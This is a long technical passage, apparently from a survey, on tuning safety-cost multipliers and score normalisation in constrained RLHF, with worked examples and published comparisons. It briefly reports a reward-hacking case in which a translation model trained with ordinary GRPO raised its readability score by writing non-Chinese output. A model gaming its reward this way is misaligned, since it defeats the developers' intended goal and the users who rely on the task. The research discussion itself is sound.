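with λ set to zero if the result is negative. Suppose the violation falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0, with K_I = 0.1 and K_P = 0.5. The integral part alone gives 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so it is still at its peak when the cost reaches the budget. With the proportional part the multiplier is 2.4, 2.2, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.0. It acts strongly at the start and eases off as the cost comes down.

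An augmented Lagrangian has nearly the same effect. It subtracts a further penalty of (κ/2) · e² from the policy's objective, where κ is another constant. The slope of this penalty is κe, so the total coefficient on the cost becomes λ + κe, which again combines an accumulated part with a part that depends on the current violation. With both remedies, random variation in a batch's cost directly changes the coefficient, so training becomes jumpy if K_P or κ is too large.

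For each update, the optimistic method first takes a trial step for both the policy and the multiplier. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step, which updates the policy using the trial multiplier and the multiplier using the trial policy. In the table, this cuts the highest share of first responses from 82% to about 67%, and the next peak is about 40%.

For language models, Li and colleagues use a shortcut that changes ln λ by 2g(t) − g(t−1) instead of the current gradient g(t). Apart from a constant, these changes add up to the sum of all the gradients, with the latest counted once more. The shortcut is therefore proportional-integral control of ln λ, with equal weight on the proportional and integral terms.

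They tested the optimistic version on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with deliberately large step sizes: 0.5 for the multiplier and about five times the Safe RLHF learning rate for the policy. It met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while ordinary training produced a less safe policy. This is good evidence that the correction helps when the step sizes are too large, but little evidence about whether ordinary training oscillates badly at the much smaller step sizes that Dai and colleagues chose.

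### Calculating the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues avoid the oscillation by finding λ first and then training the policy once. This works because the dual function depends only on the reference model and the scores, so nobody has to train a policy to evaluate it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score them for reward and safety.
2. Average the safety scores to find how safe the reference model already is. The budget takes the form of a required improvement on that level.
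3. Use the saved scores to find the λ that minimises the dual function.
4. Take pairs of responses, label a winner in each pair at random with probabilities based on r − λc, and train the policy on these artificial preferences with DPO.

Only the last step trains the language model. The developer can reuse the saved scores to calculate λ for a different budget or β.

The difficult part is estimating how one policy would behave from another policy's responses. The calculation reweights the reference model's responses as if the new policy had written them, but it can't reweight a response that never appeared in the sample. Suppose only one in 50 of the reference model's responses to a prompt is safe. A sample of 20 will contain no safe responses about two times in three, whereas a sample of 128 will contain none less than 8% of the time. When safe responses are missing, the budget looks harder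 to meet than it is, so the calculated λ is too large. Huang and colleagues found this bias with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict budgets. About 600 prompts were enough for the estimate to stabilize. Their main experiment required scores for 128,000 responses.

A second version needs no reward or cost model. The developer trains one model with DPO on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the safety comparisons, then uses the formula for the best policy to recover the scores from the two models' probabilities. Real models fit this formula only roughly, and the second version did slightly worse than the first. It also takes three training runs to produce one policy.

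A middle course is to train the policy almost to completion with one multiplier, measure its cost, adjust the multiplier and train again. Li and colleagues note that this reduces interference between the two updates but can take a lot of computation. It also measures the trained network's behavior directly, which a calculation before training can't do.

### Training directly on comparisons

DPO needs comparisons that reflect the quantity it maximises, which here is r − λc, but the workers compared responses for helpfulness and harm separately. Constrained DPO, the earlier method of Liu, Zheng and Sun, therefore trains a reward model and a cost model and uses them to relabel the data for each value of λ.

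*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gets rid of the two scoring models. First, ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons produces a reward-trained model π_r. The formula for the best policy then gives the difference in cost between two responses A and B as

c(A) − c(B) = (β/λ) · [log(π_r(A)/π(A)) − log(π_r(B)/π(B))]

All the terms on the right are probabilities from the two language models. Training adjusts π until this expression predicts which response the workers judged more harmful. The method then estimates the policy's average cost, raises or lowers λ, and repeats the training.

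Without a cost model, the algorithm estimates the cost from several people's judgments of whether each new response is unsafe. If three out of four people judge a response unsafe, the odds are 3 to 1 and the estimated cost is ln 3, or about 1.1. If all four judge it unsafe, the formula gives an infinite cost, so the algorithm needs many judgments of each response. It also needs new judgments each time λ changes.

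That required too much computing for the experiments, so the researchers used two other versions. The first fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. This saves memory, because there are only two models to train and they fit on a single 96-gigabyte processor, but it is a penalty-weight method because λ is never updated. The second started from the model trained with λ = 2 and needed less than an hour of further training on four processors. However, it measured costs with an existing cost model, which the method was meant to avoid.

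Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, reach almost the same procedure by a different route. Their method, SACPO, first trains for reward and then for safety. It relies on the fact that exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), which lets the best policy split into two factors:

π*(y) ∝ π_r(y) · exp(−λ*c(y)/β)

The second stage therefore uses the reward-trained model as its reference model, with a KL strength of β/λ. For example, β = 0.1 and λ = 2 give a strength of 0.05. If both stages use DPO, the second stage has the same loss as the policy update in the primal-dual method above.

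Splitting the training makes the data easier to collect. The helpfulness and safety datasets can contain different prompts, and one can consist of single responses marked good or bad instead of comparisons. A developer can also train for safety first. The split works only if the KL penalty has its usual form, because other measures of drift don't produce the exponential.

SACPO has no step for finding λ, so the developer has to supply it, usually by trying several values. Wachi and colleagues give an upper limit based on any cautious policy that is safely within the budget. If each policy's score is its reward after the KL penalty, λ* is at most the difference between the best policy's score and the cautious policy's score, divided by the cautious policy's slack. In the earlier three-answer example with a budget of −1, always refusing scores −2.61 and has a slack of 2, while the best policy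 scores 0.28. The limit is therefore 2.89/2, or about 1.45, and the true λ* was 0.77. Nobody knows the best policy's score beforehand, so the limit only narrows the search if the developer can guess that score.

### Choosing the multiplier at inference

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents LARA, a method that picks among a frozen model's replies. LARA also needs a multiplier, λ, and calculates it in much the same way as Huang and colleagues, starting with 2,000 prompts and 20 responses to each. The average cost never rises as λ rises, so a binary search can find the right value. Each step tries the middle of a range, checks whether the reweighted average cost is above or below the budget, and keeps the half that contains the right value.

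The researchers then repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This deliberately sets λ a little high, in case users' prompts are harder than those in the calibration set. All 10,000 searches took about two minutes.

Changing the budget only requires another search, but each request now takes more computation because it involves 20 responses and 40 scores. Each request needs at least as many candidates as calibration used per prompt, because λ would be wrong for a smaller set. The method also matches the theory less closely when λ guides the choice of each next word fragment instead of the choice among complete responses, and the paper treats that use as a heuristic.

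### When no policy can meet the budget

LARA's results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model show what happens as a budget approaches the limit of what is possible:

| Budget | Calculated λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | none | budget infeasible |

Tightening the budget from −4 to −4.25 roughly triples the multiplier λ, and tightening it further to −4.5 multiplies λ by ten. At −5 there is no solution, and the dual function has no minimum because it keeps decreasing as λ grows.

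If no policy can meet the budget, a method that calculates λ first can detect this before anyone trains a model. Primal-dual training does not detect it. J_C stays positive, so λ rises at every update, and under the Safe RLHF rule it rises faster and faster. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy updates from exploding, but the reward's share of the objective shrinks towards zero and is only 1% at λ = 99. The policy then learns almost entirely to avoid harm. It still misses the budget, and would probably refuse many requests.

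The way Safe RLHF handles the KL penalty can even prevent training from meeting a feasible budget. As λ grows, the objective approaches −c − (β/2) · KL, so the KL penalty never becomes negligible. In the three-answer example, where β is 1, this keeps the average cost from falling below about −2.95, although always refusing would give −3. If the budget were −2.97, λ would grow forever even though always refusing would meet the budget. With β = 0.1, the gap between the lowest reachable cost and −3 would be tiny.

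One safeguard is to cap the multiplier. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* that restricting the multipliers to a bounded range leaves the constrained problem unchanged if the range includes an optimal multiplier. The primal-dual DPO algorithm sets its cap at twice an upper limit like the one Wachi and colleagues derive, though in practice the researchers tune that limit by hand. If the cap is too low, the multiplier ends up stuck there, acting as a fixed penalty weight, and the policy misses the budget.

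A rising multiplier λ may mean that the budget is impossible to meet, or only that the policy is learning slowly. The average cost can help distinguish the two. If it is still falling, more training may be enough. If it has levelled off above the budget while λ keeps climbing, the developer probably has to relax the budget or improve the model's safe answers.

### Settings that still need tuning

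A budget spares the developer from choosing the final coefficient, but primal-dual training has several settings of its own.

| Setting | If it is too small | If it is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Starting multiplier | The policy may become more harmful before λ catches up | The policy may learn to refuse early on |
| Multiplier's step size | The cost stays above the budget for a long time | λ overshoots and the cost swings |
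| Averaging window | λ follows the noise in single batches | λ responds to out-of-date policies |
| Damping constant | The swings continue | Noise makes the coefficient jump around |
| Cap on the multiplier | Training misses a budget it could have met | λ can still crowd out the reward |

The policy's learning rate also matters, because a multiplier that changes slowly enough for one policy may change too quickly for one that learns more slowly. In principle, these settings don't affect the policy that training converges to. Step sizes of 0.01 and 0.04 lead to the same policy, whereas penalty weights of 1 and 4 generally don't. But Dai and colleagues trained for only three or four passes through their prompts in each round, and with so little training, the starting multiplier and the step size can affect the final model. The right step size also depends on the units of the cost, because doubling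 every cost and the budget doubles J_C and therefore the next change in ln λ.

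## What happens when reward or cost scores change scale?

If a developer retrains the reward model and its scores double, a fixed penalty weight will produce a more harmful policy, while a cost budget will still produce the same average cost. The budget does not protect against changes in the cost model's scores, because it is stated in those scores.

### Why the scores have no fixed unit

The unit of a Bradley–Terry score is partly a convention. Under the formula, a one-point lead always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater prefers the response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model, which divides the difference between two scores by a scale parameter s. This parameter is set to 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. If s were 2, every score would have to double to predict the same choices.

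The unit also depends on how consistently raters choose. Suppose 73% of raters prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to a one-point gap between their scores. If the developer hires more careful raters and 88% of them prefer A, the gap becomes two points, although neither response has changed.

Raters often compare a pair only once, so the data record a winner but no disagreement. For such a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, from 0.049 at three points to 0.0025 at six. When a neural network is trained on these data, the spread of its scores (their standard deviation) therefore also depends on how long training lasts and on whether the developer penalises large scores.

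Dai and colleagues changed the penalty on score size between rounds of Safe RLHF. They used none in the first round, then added 0.01 times the average squared score to the loss of both the reward model and the cost model in the other two. If raters compare two responses only with each other, and the scores are centred on zero, the loss with this penalty is lowest when the scores are about 3.9 points apart. Without the penalty, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Dai and colleagues also tightened the cost budget from 0 to −3 at the same time as they began to compress the scale on which it was set. To compare policies from different rounds, they had to train separate "unified" reward and cost models on data from all three.

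Testing a reward model's ranking accuracy cannot detect a change in the spread of its scores, because doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward is sufficient. A correct ranking is enough to pick the most helpful of several replies, but computing r − νc also depends on the scale of the scores, because the size of a reward gap determines how much harm it can outweigh.

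### Doubling every reward

In the earlier example, the unsafe answer, the partial answer and the refusal had rewards of 2, 1 and −1. Suppose a new reward model doubles these rewards to 4, 2 and −2, and everything else stays the same, including β = 1.

| | Unsafe answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, weight 0.77 or budget −1 | 12.9% | 61.4% | 25.7% | −1.00 |
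| Doubled rewards, weight 0.77 | 34.9% | 61.6% | 3.5% | 0.32 |
| Doubled rewards, budget −1 | 6.3% | 81.2% | 12.5% | −1.00 |

The weight is still 0.77, but each point of cost now offsets only half as much helpfulness as before. Unsafe answers rise from 13% to 35%, and the average cost rises from −1.00 to 0.32.

With a budget of −1, the multiplier rises to compensate for the new rewards. Meeting this budget still takes twice as many refusals as unsafe answers. With the new rewards, the ratio of refusals to unsafe answers is 0.4 · exp(6λ − 6), which equals 2 at λ* = 1 + (ln 5)/6, or about 1.27. If the developer caps the multiplier below this value, the policy will miss its budget. A cap of 1, for example, would have been harmless with the old rewards but is now too low.

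The policy that meets the budget is not the old one, though. The formula for the best policy depends on (r − λc)/β, and

(2r − λc) / β = (r − (λ/2)c) / (β/2)

Doubling the rewards is therefore the same as halving both the coefficient on the cost and the strength of the KL penalty. The multiplier can undo the first change but not the second, so the policy drifts further from the reference model, and its KL divergence nearly doubles from 0.33 to 0.62. In this example the drift looks like an improvement, with fewer unsafe answers and fewer refusals. With a real reward model, more drift also gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the scores. The developer would have to double β as well to recover the original policy exactly.

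### Doubling or shifting every cost

Ramirez and colleagues argue that constraint levels carry over to new models more naturally than coefficients do, because a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the functions it combines. The example above supports this for changes in the reward. However, a budget's effect also depends on scale when the cost is learned, so a change in the cost's scale can change how strict the budget is.

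Suppose a new cost model doubles every cost, so the three answers cost 6, −2 and −6. A budget of −1 now means −0.5 in the old units. If the new model instead adds 1 to every cost, the answers cost 4, 0 and −2, and a budget of −1 means −2 in the old units. The table gives the results with the original rewards, and the last column converts the average cost back to the old units.

| | Unsafe answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Average cost, old units |
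|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled costs, weight 0.77 | 0.3% | 33.6% | 66.0% | −2.31 |
| Doubled costs, budget −1 | 21.9% | 59.3% | 18.8% | −0.50 |
| Costs plus 1, weight 0.77 | 12.9% | 61.4% | 25.7% | −1.00 |
| Costs plus 1, budget −1 | 1.3% | 46.0% | 52.7% | −2.00 |

Doubling the costs makes the fixed weight much stricter, and two replies in three become refusals. It makes the budget of −1 laxer, and unsafe answers rise from 13% to 22%, even though the average cost in the training logs would be exactly −1, as required. The direction depends on the budget's sign. A budget of +1 would become stricter, and a budget of 0 would not change, because an average cost of 0 stays 0 when doubled. Doubling the costs would therefore not have affected the budget of 0 that Dai and colleagues used in their first round, but it would have loosened their later budget of −3.

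Adding a constant to every cost has no effect under a fixed penalty weight, because it changes the penalised scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. It does change what a cost budget requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model trained on comparisons has a separate, arbitrary zero level for each prompt. A cost model trained only on rankings could add 2 to the cost of every response to a chemistry prompt and subtract 1 from the cost of every response to a cooking prompt, and fit its data just as well. The average cost would then depend partly on how many prompts are about chemistry.

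The safety labels in Safe RLHF roughly fix the zero point of the cost scores for every prompt, but not their spread. A developer who wants to keep using a learned cost could score the same set of responses with the old and new cost models, then use the comparison to convert the budget to the new scale. This works well only if the new scores are close to a stretched or shifted version of the old ones.

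### Costs that count violations

An indicator cost, which is 1 for a broken rule and 0 otherwise, removes the arbitrary unit, because its average is a violation rate.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed such indicator costs for characters in video games because it is hard to know what limit is sensible for a general cost. In an earlier study of simulated robots, researchers first had to train an agent without limits to find the usual range of its costs. With an indicator, the limit is a violation rate between 0 and 1. This also works for an agent that takes many steps, because dividing its expected total cost by a known constant gives the violation rate. The constant depends only on the number of steps and the weight given to later steps.

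Their example also shows how hard it can be to meet target rates with fixed weights. A character had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. Roy and colleagues tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker alone, every weight met the requirement. When lava was added, only 2 of 49 combinations met both requirements and did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

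Limits with moving multipliers worked when the researchers imposed each of five requirements separately. When they imposed all five together, the agent satisfied them but stopped making progress towards the goal. They fixed this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. They also kept the multipliers from growing without bound by making the weights on the reward and all the costs add up to 1.

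In the three-answer example, an indicator gives the unsafe answer a cost of 1 and the other two a cost of 0. If the budget allows 12.9% unsafe answers, the same rate as under the learned cost, the best policy gives 79.9% partial answers and 7.2% refusals, compared with 61.4% and 25.7% under the learned cost. Refusals fall because the indicator gives them the same cost as partial answers, while the learned cost rated them as safer.

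However, an indicator ignores severity, so a mildly rude reply counts as much as working instructions for a bomb unless the developer writes a separate rule, with its own limit, for each. The developer also needs a way to decide whether each response breaks the rule. If a response counts as a violation whenever its learned cost is above zero, doubling the costs makes no difference, but shifting the zero point changes which responses count.

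### Normalising scores within a group

Many developers now rescale scores automatically during training. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Comparing responses within the group replaces the critic, a separate network that older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) use to predict how well a response will score.

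With two scores, a developer has to decide whether to combine them before normalising or afterwards. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out what the order does to the weights. Let λ_R be the weight on the reward and λ the multiplier on the cost. Combining first gives the score

S = λ_R · r − λ · c

and the advantage A = (S − mean of S)/σ_S, where σ_S is the standard deviation of S in the group. Now write Z_R for the normalised reward and Z_C for the normalised cost, so that r minus its mean is σ_R · Z_R, and c minus its mean is σ_C · Z_C. Substituting these into the advantage gives

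A = (λ_R σ_R / σ_S) · Z_R − (λ σ_C / σ_S) · Z_C

The effective weight on the normalised cost is therefore λσ_C/σ_S instead of λ. The denominator contains λ too, since

σ_S² = λ_R² σ_R² + λ² σ_C² − 2 λ_R λ · Cov(r, c)

so changing the multiplier on the cost also changes the effective weight on the reward. With several costs, changing one multiplier changes the effective weights of all the others. Normalising each score first and combining afterwards gives λ_R · Z_R − λ · Z_C, in which each weight is exactly the number the developer or the training algorithm chose.

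For example, suppose λ_R is 1, the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 1, the costs have a standard deviation of 3, and the two are uncorrelated.

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined first: weight on reward | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Combined first: weight on cost | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Normalised first: weight on reward | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised first: weight on cost | 0.5 | 1 |

When the developer combines the scores first, doubling λ raises the effective weight on the cost by only 14% and cuts the weight on the reward by 43%.

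Within a single group, combining the scores before normalizing still gives the right tradeoff. The ratio between the two effective weights is λσ_C to λ_Rσ_R, as the expression λ_R r − λc implies, and dividing by σ_S only rescales the whole update. The problem arises when training adds up the updates from many prompts, because σ_S differs between them. In a group where every response is equally helpful, σ_R is 0 and σ_S equals λσ_C. The effective weight on the cost is then 1 for any positive λ, so a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as a multiplier of 100.

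Normalising first causes its own distortion because it measures reward and cost in standard deviations, whose size also differs between prompts. With an indicator cost, a single violation among eight responses lies 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, but if there are four violations, each lies only 1 away. Training therefore penalises a violation more when fewer of the responses have one. With a learned cost, normalising can turn trivial differences into a signal as strong as any other, for example when all the replies to a question about pasta have costs between −3.1 and −2.9. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that normalising first does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. A budget still applies to the unnormalised average cost, so training can check whether the policy meets it, but the resulting policy may not be the most helpful one within the budget.

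### Fixed weights on normalised scores

Normalising each score before combining them also keeps changes of scale from altering the effect of a fixed weight. If every reward doubles, the standard deviation doubles too, so the normalised reward stays the same. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that multiplying a reward by any positive number, or adding any constant to it, leaves the order of the advantages unchanged. This is not guaranteed when the rewards are combined before normalising.

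They also measured each reward's influence on training by its correlation with the advantage. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, combining them before normalising gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the reward with the smaller spread has little influence on training. Normalising each reward before combining them gives 0.71 for both.

The MO-GRPO translation experiments used one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and the readability scores varied more. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO to translate English into Chinese learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese. The share of non-Chinese outputs rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7%. With MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward before adding them with equal weights, the share was 5.6%. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text reduced it further, to 1.2% with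 GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO.

Another of their tests suggests that the statistics need not come from the group. They estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept those values fixed throughout training. This prevented the problem about as well as MO-GRPO did. The drawback is that other data can have different statistics, and this mismatch made training unstable. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with reward models. It keeps the rewards comparable by using the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, estimated by running the untrained policy over all the training prompts. *DARC* (2026), which combines several scorers when choosing among finished replies, normalises the scores separately for each prompt.

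Equal weights are a poor choice for goals of unequal importance, such as safety and style, the example Ichihara and colleagues give. They can also stall training when goals conflict. In a test with one reward for answer quality, which tended to favour long answers, and another for staying near a set length, MO-GRPO barely changed a Llama model's scores. Quality went from 5.26 to 5.28 and the length score stayed at 0.42, while ordinary GRPO raised quality to 5.56 but lowered the length score to 0.37. Ichihara and colleagues consider MO-GRPO's behaviour right in this case, but it would often be wrong for helpfulness and harm. If helpfulness and harm rose together exactly, the normalised reward and the normalised cost would cancel out at equal weights, and the policy would learn nothing.

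*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allows unequal weights. It normalises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its fixed weight, adds the results and normalises the sum over the batch. The last step divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, so it doesn't change the balance between rewards.

GDPO was designed to fix a different problem with combining scores before normalizing them. Suppose a response earns one point for each of two tests it passes. If one response scores 0 and another scores 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the scores are 0 and 2, although the better response now passes both tests. GDPO normalizes the scores for each test separately before adding them, so it gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. In tests of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on calling software tools, 80.7% of outputs were correctly formatted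 with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO, and average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 30.2%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation did worse than both, and none of its outputs had the correct format.

Developers have taken up the idea quickly. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses GDPO's scheme to prevent any one reward from dominating because of its scale. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) normalises two bonus rewards within each batch and adds them to the main reward with a weight of 0.1.

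A weight on normalised scores is easier to interpret than one on raw scores, but developers still can't predict a model's behaviour from it. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly and in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The model learned to keep answers short much more easily than to get them right. Halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by only 0.6 percentage points with GDPO and 0.2 with GRPO. The share rose clearly only when they cut the weight to a quarter of its original value. The effects of the weights became more predictable when the model earned the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO at full weight, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

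### Budgets on normalised scores

Girgis and colleagues combined separate normalisation with budgets. Their method, Constrained GRPO, uses indicator costs, adjusts each multiplier according to the measured violation rate, and applies the multipliers to the normalised scores. As in Roy and colleagues' method, the weights sum to 1, so raising one still lowers the others, but the scores no longer share the denominator σ_S.

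They first tried it on a simulated agent that crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal. Lava covers a fifth of the squares, and the agent must keep its battery above 10%. The budgets allowed violations of each rule 1% of the time. When the researchers normalised before combining, both violation rates settled near 1%, and the results varied less across five repeated runs. When they combined before normalising, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the multipliers were small, and the agent reached the goal less reliably. The effective weights were larger than the multipliers and much noisier, and around 150,000 steps into training, the order of importance of the goal and the lava reversed.

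The difference was just as clear with fixed weights. When the scores were combined before normalising, a lava weight of only 0.01 kept the agent out of the lava almost completely. When they were normalised first, the agent entered the lava gradually less often as the weight rose. Much of this difference probably comes from groups in which the rewards have no spread. Once every attempt in a group reaches the goal, only the lava distinguishes them, so any weight above zero has its full effect if the scores are combined first.

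The driving test was more realistic. A 3-billion-parameter model that processes images and text had to plan a car's path. Its budgets allowed a 1% violation rate each for causing collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The table shows the overall driving score, from 0 to 1, on 450 real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones that start from a bad position. The researchers chose two sets of fixed weights after looking at the starting model's weaknesses, and the table shows results for the better set. PPO-Lagrangian uses the same budgets but has a critic instead of group comparisons.

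| | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Fixed weights, combined first | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Fixed weights, normalised first | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Budgets, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Budgets, normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Normalising first helped with both fixed weights and budgets. But PPO-Lagrangian did best on the synthetic scenes, where it avoided causing a collision 89.5% of the time, against 85.3% for Constrained GRPO. It also drove more cautiously, with a progress score of 0.767 against 0.863. Neither method came close to the 99% target for staying in the drivable area, with Constrained GRPO reaching 92.8% on real scenes and 83.0% on synthetic ones.

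The last test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models had to keep their answers short, subject to limits on wrong answers, wrong formats and answers that were not whole numbers. The table shows the share of correct answers for three model sizes and, in brackets, the average answer length in tokens.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |
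| GDPO, fixed weights | 62.9% (297) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
| Budgets, combined first | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Budgets, normalised first | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |

The two rows with budgets differ only in whether normalising comes before or after combining. Normalising first gave more correct answers at every size, so its advantage within GRPO is clear. The comparison with GDPO is harder to interpret because GDPO's answers at 7 billion parameters were half as long but less often correct, which may reflect the tradeoff set by its weights. At the same size, PPO-Lagrangian, which does not use group normalisation, was slightly more accurate than Constrained GRPO, but its answers were longer and it needed a critic.

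Even with violation rates, the researchers had to set a different budget for each model. They required 75% correct answers from the smallest model, 90% from the middle one and 95% from the largest, because an unreachable target can stall training. All three models met their targets on the training problems but fell short on the test problems, the largest by about six percentage points.

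## Which approach does better in direct comparisons?

Budgets have beaten fixed weights in most published comparisons, but usually in experiments by researchers proposing a budget method. Researchers proposing fixed weights have likewise reported better results than Safe RLHF, which uses a budget. The results therefore depend heavily on how fair each comparison was. Ideally, researchers would try about as many settings for each method, train both on the same measure of harm, and evaluate them with a judge that played no part in training. None of the tests on harmful requests clearly meets all three conditions.

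### Seven fixed weights against Safe RLHF

The best-known comparison comes from the original Safe RLHF study. Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They trained it on r − νc, once for each of seven fixed weights ν (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). They also trained it with a cost budget and a multiplier that changed during training. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

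The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. Dai and colleagues show the win rates only in a plot, so the exact margins are hard to tell.

The test was fair in that both sides used the same reward and cost models and GPT-4 had no part in the training, but the choice of prompts was weaker. According to Wachi and colleagues, the GPT-4 evaluation judged both helpfulness and harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In their own early experiments, they noticed that judging helpfulness on such prompts makes safe models look more helpful than people would find them. With only 83 prompts, a win rate of 70% also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

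It is harder to judge whether both methods were tuned equally. Dai and colleagues report seven fixed weights and one configuration of Safe RLHF, but they may have tried others. In the first round, Safe RLHF's multiplier started at 1, which was one of the two best fixed weights, so the method had a good starting value.

Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. No fixed-weight model went through the same three rounds, so this result doesn't show how the two approaches compare. The data and the scoring models also changed between rounds, and from the second round the prompts included some from red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Nobody knows how much of the drop came from the moving multiplier. The cost model mattered, because harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced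 it with the output of an ordinary safety classifier.

### Why did every fixed weight lose?

In theory, nearly every budget has a matching weight, so it is odd that all seven weights did worse. A likely reason is that the grid was coarse, so the matching weight could easily lie between two of the values tested. In the earlier three-answer example, increasing the weight from 0.77 to 1 raised refusals from 26% to 38%.

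But a coarse grid should only make a developer miss the intended tradeoff. Each weight's best policy is also the best policy for some budget. A weight that is slightly too high therefore gives a model that is less helpful and more harmless than intended, and it can't give one that is worse on both counts. If Safe RLHF beat the weights of 1 and 2 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as Dai and colleagues' description suggests, then the grid is not the whole explanation. (This reasoning applies to the scores of the reward and cost models, and GPT-4's verdicts may not follow those scores exactly.)

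Unfinished training is a more plausible cause. The argument for a matching weight applies to the best possible policies, and training may not reach them in three passes through the prompts. In a short run, the final policy depends on every value the coefficient took during training. Dai and colleagues report that the multiplier was smaller when the model met its budget, so the model could have learned caution under a high multiplier and then recovered some helpfulness under a lower one. With enough further training at the lower value, it would lose the extra caution, but in a short run it might keep some. A developer could get the same benefit without a budget by starting with a high weight and lowering it on a schedule.

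Safe RLHF also differs from a plain weighted sum in ways unrelated to its cost limit. Its KL penalty weakens as the multiplier falls, as explained earlier. Its loss also includes a term that keeps training the model on its instruction-tuning data, and dividing the reward and cost by 1 + λ keeps them in proportion to that term. If the fixed-weight runs lacked this division, a weight of 100 would have left the instruction-tuning term with little effect.

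The network's limits are the least likely explanation. A network's tradeoff curve can have dents that no fixed weight reaches, as in the cosine problem, but a moving multiplier also has trouble reaching them. Ramirez and colleagues solved the cosine problem with a moving multiplier for every limit they tried between 0.1 and 0.8, but only after adding strong proportional-integral damping. Without damping, x oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end of the range.

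Damping acts like an added quadratic penalty, (κ/2)(sin x − ε)². For ε = 0.6, it raises the weighted sum's second derivative at the solution from −1.25 to −1.25 + 0.64κ, so any κ above about 2 turns the local maximum there into a local minimum. Safe RLHF had no damping, so it would probably also have failed if the curve had a dent.

One more training run could show whether Safe RLHF did better because the grid of fixed weights missed a good value or because its multiplier changed during training. Dai and colleagues could train a model with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value. If that model matched Safe RLHF, the gap in the grid would explain the difference. If it did worse, changing the multiplier during training must have helped.

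### Hitting a target with twenty settings

Ramirez and colleagues tested how hard it is to choose a setting that meets a given limit. They used 400 points in a plane, split evenly between two classes, and a linear classifier that had to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. Because only half the points belong to class 0, the classifier has to give up some accuracy to meet the limit. They tried each of 20 numbers between 0 and 100 both as a fixed weight and as the step size of a moving multiplier that started at zero. The table shows six of the 20.

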